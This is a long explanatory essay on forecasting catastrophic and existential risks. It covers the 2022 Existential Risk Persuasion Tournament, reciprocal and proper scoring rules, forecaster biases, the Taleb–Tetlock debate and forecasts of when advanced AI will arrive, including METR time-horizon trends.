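People also disagreed about how advanced the AI in the slow scenario was. One critic thought that even this scenario described something close to AGI and objected that there was no slower option. A co-author of the report replied that others had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. If respondents disagree that much about where AI stands today, two of them can give the same answer and expect very different futures.

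### Why small probabilities are hard to get

People tend to make two opposite errors when they estimate small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes both, citing 1979 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In most situations people underweight a very unlikely event or treat its probability as zero, but when someone asks them to think about the event, they exaggerate its probability. Surveying people about an unlikely catastrophe may therefore create some of the concern the survey is meant to measure.

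The answer scale can greatly change people's estimates. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

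| Risk by 2100 | Answer in percent | Answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate of extinction risk implies 400 million expected deaths, while the second implies only about 530 deaths. A government would reorganise itself around the danger if it believed the first estimate, but would do nothing if it believed the second.

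The experiment changed both the scale and the examples, so it doesn't show which caused the difference. A percentage scale draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list that includes 1 in 10 million draws them towards very small ones. A cleaner test would give some people percentages with the same examples and others "1 in X" with no examples. The lower answer also isn't necessarily better. Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times the public's "1 in X" figure for all causes.

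It is unclear how far the problem extends to experts and superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guessed that both groups were less susceptible, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect was a factor of nearly a million, so a much weaker one could still be large. If the switch lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% risk would become 1 in 33,000.

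Researchers have proposed several remedies, none of them well tested yet. One is to ask for comparisons, such as whether the event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Another is to ask first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a figure within it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend splitting an unlikely event into a chain of conditional steps, so that forecasters can work with numbers like 10% for as long as possible. Three steps at 10% each give 0.1%. As with milestones, the result will be too low if people treat related steps as independent.

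The easiest safeguard is to check whether a person's answers are consistent. For example, the chance of a war within three years cannot be lower than the chance of one in the first year. Even superforecasters fail such tests. In the survey after the tournament, their median probability of a year with more than 15% economic growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, so at least one of them must have given the later date a lower probability than the earlier one.

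### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and worked in teams on written explanations. They could win prize money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

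| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

All these figures are medians, and individual answers varied widely. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI. But Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers.

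The expert sample was not representative. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about human extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating human extinction may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

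The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer to agreement, but according to Morris, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the most contested questions, such as extinction caused by AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. Opinions did shift within the groups. On the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%, though only nine experts answered.

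Some participants blamed the format, which had them debate mostly anonymous teammates in comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and spending 90 minutes on a single first forecast. Others suspected that belonging to a team of "experts" or "superforecasters" made people defend their side. These explanations are plausible, but both groups had months to read each other's best arguments, so they probably also differed in how much weight they gave to arguments they already knew.

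More debate won't settle a disagreement like that, but events might, if the two sides expect different ones. In this tournament they mostly did not. On many of the questions about the next few years, people who were very worried about 2100 and people who were not gave similar answers, so the outcomes could not show who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed a way to find better questions. Let X be the distant catastrophe and A a possible event in the near future. Forecasters estimate the chance of X if A happens and if it doesn't, and the value of asking about A is roughly

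|average P(X | A) − average P(X | not A)| ÷ typical spread of the forecasts in each case.

If forecasters on average give X a 14% chance with A and a 6% chance without it, and the standard deviation in each case is 4 percentage points, the ratio is the 8-point difference divided by 4, or 2. If A is a baseball team winning the World Series, the ratio is about zero. The formula leaves out how likely A is. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's forecast of nuclear war, but it is so unlikely that people would almost never learn anything from asking about it.

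### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so for questions that ran beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

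In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. A forecaster who makes no effort answers 0, one who does a quick search answers 100 million, and one who models the question carefully answers 500 million. Any of these numbers wins if all three choose it, so the prize alone does not favour the careful answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, they can win only by doing it too.

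The method's weakness is easiest to see in the formula for the best answer. Let m be a forecaster's own estimate of the truth and g the answer she expects from the others. If she cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, she should report

(α × m + π × g) / (α + π).

If she expects the others to share her estimate, m and g are equal and she reports what she believes. Suppose instead that she has done the modelling and her estimate is 500 million, but she expects the others to say 100 million. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should report 200 million, so the method rewards her for hiding what she knows.

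Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risks of private information, laziness and collusion. Their answer is to recruit only forecasters with strong records, put them in large teams and keep the membership anonymous. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That figure assumes they search independently, but people with similar training tend to look in the same places.

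In June 2021 the team tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known within the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to one of three groups. The first could win a prize for being close to the outcome, the second for being close to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups had almost identical typical errors (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better), and both did better than the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcome.

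This is good evidence that predicting a panel's answers can motivate people as well as predicting real events does, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize and would learn the outcomes within weeks, so they had a reason to be accurate and their answers could soon be checked. With a forecast for 2100, no outcome will come soon enough to correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

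The team also asked two groups of a dozen skilled forecasters how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. Comparing forecasts of deaths with and without a mask mandate can mislead, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Forecasters may therefore expect more deaths with a mandate even if they are sure masks save lives. The team avoided this by asking what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The two groups' estimates were close, but *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that forecasters could agree because they had all copied the results of the same leading paper. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions".

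The 2022 tournament reduced the incentive to conform by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of what the other participants would say. The reciprocal score depended only on the prediction, so forecasters could report an unusual estimate without losing points. However, the score also didn't reward them for making their own estimate accurate.

Forecasters with high reciprocal scores were less worried about extinction. Among superforecasters, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% overall and 0.088% for the top fifth by reciprocal score. Among AI experts, it was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, a group of only five people. Hadshar gives a reason to doubt that this shows the best judges see less danger. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher only because they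 were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

There is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also make more accurate short-range forecasts. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

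## Scoring dated forecasts of rare events

To compare the accuracy of two groups of forecasters, statisticians score each forecast against its outcome and average the scores over many forecasts. They use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Three scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast G and the outcome X, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

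(G − X)².

A forecaster who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 20% or 40% would raise her expected score to 0.22.

The logarithmic score is −log(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 30% scores 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

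The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.01%. Under the Brier score, her average penalty for this mistake is about 0.0001 per question, the same as for reporting 50% when the true chance is 51%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake about 180 times as heavily as the second. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

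A forecast of a date needs a score for the whole arrival distribution. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If G(t) is the reported probability that the event has happened by time t, and T is when it happens, then

CRPS = ∫ (G(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt,

where 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. For each date, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by then?", and the integral adds these up over all dates. The result is in years. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years and the event happens after five. Her score is

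5³/1,200 + 15³/1,200 = 2.9 years.

Someone who was certain of year 10 scores 5, the number of years the forecast was off by. If the event does happen in year 10, that forecast scores 0 and the even spread scores 1.7.

### 227 years to tell 1% from 2%

A proper score identifies the better forecaster only in the long run, and for catastrophes the long run is very long. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance every year and another gives it 2%. A year without the event has a probability of 0.99 under the first forecast and 0.98 under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.01. For the record to favour 1% over 2% by ten to one, the number of quiet years n must satisfy

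(0.99/0.98)ⁿ = 10,

which gives n = 227.

Even this is optimistic, because if the true rate is 1%, there is only about a 10% chance of 227 years without an event. A single event favours the 2% forecast by two to one, which cancels the evidence from 68 quiet years. With the events expected at a 1% rate included, the correct forecaster's average lead (on a logarithmic scale) reaches ten to one after about 740 years. The calculation also assumes a constant rate.

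Forecasters can get the same evidence faster by covering many risks at once. If 227 independent risks all had a 1% chance per year or all had a 2% chance, a single year with no events would favour 1% by ten to one. Insurers can check their rates this way. The method doesn't help much with global catastrophes, because there are few of them to ask about, they share causes, and skill at judging one may not carry over to another.

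### Why impatient forecasters name early dates

The timing of scores also affects what forecasters report. Someone who forecasts a huge volcanic eruption within 20 years could be proved right next month, but someone who forecasts that there won't be one has to wait the full 20 years. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event. The problem affects questions that settle whenever the event happens (time-varying questions), but not questions that settle on a date known in advance (time-fixed questions), such as who will win an election.

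Let F(t) be the arrival distribution a forecaster believes. Suppose she receives her score as soon as the event happens, or at the closing date τ if it hasn't happened by then, and cares about a score received after t years only e^(−rt) times as much as one received now. Hoga and Lehmann prove that she minimises her expected discounted CRPS by reporting

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)],

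where E stands for an average over the dates she considers possible. The fraction divides the average discount factor for events that happen by time t by the average for all events. Early events are discounted less, so the fraction is never below 1, and she does best by reporting a probability at least as high as the one she believes at every date.

In their example, the forecaster thinks every date up to τ is equally likely, so F(t) = t/τ. Her best report is then

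G(t) = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rτ)).

With a closing date 20 years away and a discount rate of 5% a year, a forecaster who believes there is a 50% chance that the event happens within ten years should report 62%. Her reported median time to the event is 7.6 years instead of 10, and it falls to 5.7 years at a discount rate of 10%. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

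The incentive also leads her to overstate the probability that the event happens at all. If she believes there is a 50% chance of the event within the 20 years, spread evenly, her best report at a discount rate of 5% is 63%. If she believes 1%, it is 1.7%. When a question can resolve early only as "no", the incentive is to understate the probability. Germany could be knocked out of the 2018 World Cup weeks before anyone could win it, so an impatient forecaster had reason to understate its chances.

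Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, which awards reputation points based on a logarithmic score soon after each question settles. They classified by hand the 2,005 yes-or-no questions that had to be settled by August 2024:

- 775 were time-fixed, such as whether Apple would announce a virtual-reality headset at its 2023 developers' conference.
- 798 were time-varying and could only come true early, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Crimea and Russia before 2024.
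- 197 could only be ruled out early.
- 235 were ambiguous.

They then compared the first two groups, using 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind. The forecasters were well calibrated on time-fixed questions, meaning that their probabilities matched how often the events happened. Their forecasts were too high on time-varying questions. The table shows the average forecasts implied by the straight lines Hoga and Lehmann fitted.

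| How often the events happened | Forecast, time-fixed | Forecast, time-varying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

The gap almost disappears at low probabilities, where most forecasts of catastrophes lie. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that a general tendency to overstate small probabilities hides it there. The straight line is also only approximate, since it implies an impossible forecast of 100.4% for time-varying events that happen 90% of the time.

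The two kinds of question differ in subject. Elections, for example, account for 25% of the forecasts on time-fixed questions and 3% of those on time-varying ones. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the data to balance 80 topics and tags. They also compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question, in case different people chose different kinds. They then repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, and then only the last, which cut the data from 215,581 forecasts to 56,081. The gap remained about the same size each time.

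These checks show that the gap is real, but not that impatience causes it. Hoga and Lehmann concede that they cannot distinguish impatience from a cognitive bias specific to time-varying questions. They think impatience is more likely because forecasts tended to be too low on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", as expected if forecasters are impatient. But that pattern was less clear, and most of those questions were about sports and other competitions. Forecasters who expect too much change could also make both errors if the early outcome is usually a change and the late one is usually no change.

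The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. Half of the forecasts were made 118 days or less before the question settled. By Hoga and Lehmann's formula for the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% would report 79% only if they valued a score received early about 60% more than one received at the deadline. Few people would discount reputation points that heavily over a few months. The theorem is sound, but the Metaculus data probably reflect something else as well.

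Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies, all with drawbacks:

- Organisers could increase rewards over time to cancel out the discounting, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate.
- They could replace "When will China invade Taiwan?" with "Will China have invaded Taiwan by 1 January?" and pay nobody before that day, even if the invasion comes sooner. A series of such dates gives a rough arrival distribution, but forecasters may not care about rewards on the distant ones.
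- They could offer no reward, but then forecasters would have less reason to be careful, and they would still care about their reputations.
- They could correct the forecasts afterwards, if they knew how much forecasters exaggerate.

Hoga and Lehmann prefer fixed dates for most purposes. This works for formal tournaments, but a pundit whose prediction comes true early will still get credit immediately.

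### Scoring only some of the forecasts

Scoring only the questions that settle early can make even well-calibrated forecasts look biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within ten years, with that chance spread evenly over the decade, and no event can be ruled out early. After three years, about 12 events will have happened and the other 88 questions will still be open. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will find that every event happened and conclude that the 40% forecasts were far too low. After ten years, about 40 of the 100 events will have happened, as forecast.

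Hoga and Lehmann call this the "surprisingly early bias". To avoid it, they removed 35 Metaculus questions that might still have been open in August 2024 if the event had not happened. The same bias affects any claim that events keep happening sooner than forecasters expected, unless the count includes forecast events that have not happened.

A related mistake is to judge forecasters only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe how the press celebrated economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. After the L'Aquila earthquake, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, though the scientists were later acquitted. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that false alarms don't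 count against such a forecaster, because nobody evaluates the forecast when the disaster does not occur.

Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and the "extremist" raised that forecaster's forecast by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

| Average squared error | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
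|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Largest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores better than the perfect forecaster on extreme outcomes, but only when outcomes are hard to predict. With little noise, the perfect forecaster wins on the extremes too.

The same formula applies to an impatient forecaster and to one judged by a public that notices only disasters. If an outcome y counts with weight w(y), and the forecaster believes the outcomes have density g(y), she does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). With impatience, the weight falls over time. When the public notices only disasters, all other outcomes have zero weight.

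Someone who cares mainly about extremes can score forecasts fairly by scoring every case and giving more weight to high thresholds. For floods, this means adding up the Brier scores for "Will the water stay below six metres?", "below seven metres?" and so on, in dry years as well as wet ones. Under such a score, the perfect forecaster in the simulation got 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, however, weighted scores were generally no better than the plain logarithmic score at identifying the better forecaster. It is also fair to group forecasts by their stated probability, for example by counting how many of the events forecast at 20% happened.

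### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions. On the first 38 to settle, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

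Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
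| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Improvements in the same language models led to all four mistakes, so the mistakes were not independent. The Olympiad result also has some of the surprisingly-early bias, because the question asked for a year and could be settled by mid-2025 only if AI had already succeeded. The other three rows are less affected because they concern test scores, not dates.

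Both groups made the opposite error with green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

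Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they showed no sign of beating the trend algorithm. Anyone who commissions a panel of forecasters should therefore also calculate the trend and ask the panel to justify departing from it.

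The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved the most trust. Unlike high reciprocal scores, short-run accuracy showed no statistically significant correlation with estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, but with only 38 questions, a modest link could easily have gone undetected.

Some of the questions that settle in 2030 could provide more evidence, but how much depends on the answer. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

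### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, was at first sceptical of long-range forecasting. According to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, his 2005 book showed that accurate long-term political forecasting is nearly impossible, and the later tournaments focused on the near term. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that even an excellent record in such tournaments is not evidence about extreme risks.

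The dispute grew out of a joint paper, Taleb and Tetlock's *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which distinguished yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the gain or loss depends on how large the event is. Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) illustrated the difference with a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because a fall, though less likely, could be much larger than a rise.

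For a catastrophe, let P(x) be the probability that more than x people die. The expected deaths from events that kill more than K people are

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

A forecast of P(K) determines only the first term. If the distribution has a heavy tail in which P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), with α above 1, the average size of an event beyond K is α/(α − 1) times K. Suppose two people both forecast a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than 10 million. If α is 2, such a disaster kills 20 million on average, and the expected toll is 200,000 deaths a year. If α is 1.1, the average is 110 million and the expected toll is 1.1 million deaths a year. The two forecasts would earn the same Brier score, although the expected toll is more than five times as high in the second case.

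For the epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied, α is about 0.7, which is why their fitted curve has no finite average. With that α, an epidemic half as likely as another is about 2.6 times as intense, so small errors in probability correspond to large errors in size.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored them wanted better answers to questions that would be resolved soon, and the organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

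Tetlock and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. Better forecasters can raise the same number of correct alarms with fewer false ones, and policymakers can then decide how many false alarms to accept. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all events raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where no event occurs, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. That accuracy would be very useful for events with a 30% chance. But if the event happens in one case out of 1,000, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for each correct one, and ordinary forecasters about 620.

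Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. They summarise their critics as saying that it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated. Their best counterargument is that deciding which precautions to take also requires estimating probabilities. Taleb wants society to guard against disasters that could spread without limit, but he accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous. Separating these from the serious claims requires judging how likely each claimed disaster is, and without that judgement anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

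Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected Tetlock's claim that the two approaches are complementary, and read the 2013 paper as saying "the exact opposite". They argue that people should study the shape of the distribution, because the probability of crossing a threshold and the expected harm beyond it can move in opposite directions. They also ask whether changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock and colleagues had offered a more favourable example, in which early warnings in autumn 2019 raised a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

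Taleb is right that one probability is a poor guide to expected harm, but forecasters can give several. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than 10 million people at 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected toll from such disasters could then be anywhere from 100,000 to 80 million deaths a year. If they add a 0.3% chance of more than 100 million deaths and a 0.05% chance of more than a billion, the range narrows to between about 800,000 and 7.2 million.

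The more serious difficulty is that over half of the upper figure comes from the 0.05%, which nobody can check within a lifetime. The tournament results published in 2025 support Taleb on this point, since one could not tell from accuracy on short-run questions whose estimates of extreme risks to believe, but they don't show that his method does better. Estimating the shape of a tail requires a record of past events, such as the one for epidemics, and some of the dangers in the tournament have no such record.

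### Forecasts that prevent the event they describe

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If scientists warn of a flood and the government builds a dike, the town stays dry and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that if climate scientists allow for the policies their warnings will prompt, their forecasts become less alarming and may no longer prompt those policies.

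Such a forecast can still be accurate if the response is gradual. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% when nobody expects it, and that people take more precautions the higher the published forecast q, so that the actual chance is 40% × (1 − q). Publishing 40% lowers the actual chance to 24%, so that forecast is too high, but publishing 29% lowers it to about 29%. A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that there is always a forecast that stays correct once published if the actual chance changes smoothly with the published one.

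A forecast that remains accurate after it is published may not exist if the response is sudden. Suppose the government acts only when the forecast exceeds 20%, and that acting cuts the chance of disaster from 30% to 5%. Any published forecast above 20% makes the true chance 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 30%, so no published forecast can match the true chance.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts, in this case 30% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Both can be correct, and the government can compare them to see how much acting would reduce the risk. Some disagreements may also arise because one person assumes that governments will respond to a danger and another assumes that they won't.

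Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the government acts, nobody will learn whether the 30% forecast for inaction was right, so a forecaster can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without being caught. The partial test ban of 1963 kept C. P. Snow's ten-year warning about nuclear bombs from being fully checked.

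## Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

In spring 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The dates differ partly because the forecasts were made six months apart, and may also differ because the forecasts are about different events.

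### What has to arrive

People who discuss AI timelines may mean when AI will gain a new ability, when that ability will affect the physical world, or when humans will no longer be able to change the outcome. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such meanings. Even forecasts of abilities use different milestones. The first four in the table come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Lifland and Halstead, and the last comes from the expert panel.

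| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
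| Superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI, as the panel defined it | A product on sale outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

The automated coder is a weaker milestone than its name suggests. Suppose a company's engineers could do 50% of its present coding without AI, and AI could do 60% without the engineers. The company has an automated coder because it would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but it would still lose 40% of its present coding if it laid them off.

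### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

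The question separates whether AGI will arrive from when, so the overall chance of arrival by each date is the 80% multiplied by the conditional chance for that date. The average yearly hazard over a period depends on how much the chance that AGI has not arrived falls. Between 2039 and 2050, for example, that chance falls from 80% to 60%, so the hazard is log(0.8/0.6)/11, or 2.6% a year.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance | Yearly hazard since the previous date |
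|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% (from 2026) |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date that would appear in a headline. The hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is also nearly flat. A forecaster who thought AGI could come in any year, and had little evidence about which, would give much the same answers. Individual experts may not think this way, because the hazard calculated from a group's median answers can look flat even if each member expects AGI in a particular decade.

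Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate result, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. Multiplying each expert's two answers instead gives overall chances by 2050 of 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. The institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

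### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

The panel also forecast a measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the model to succeed more often.

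An AI model with a two-hour horizon can do only some of the work that people do in two hours. The tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human testers know as little about the project as a new hire would. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

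The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models since 2024, a roughly tenfold increase each year. It also plots a possible return to the seven-month pace by the end of 2026.

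When the panel's survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours requires 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 at the old seven-month pace. The median expert therefore expected slower progress than even the slower of the two trends. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours.

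Using the horizon to date a milestone also requires knowing how long a horizon the milestone needs, and nobody knows that. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, asked whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. The table starts from a horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| 80% horizon needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
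|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2028 | 2029 |
| One year | 2029 | 2031 |
| 100 years | 2031 | 2035 |

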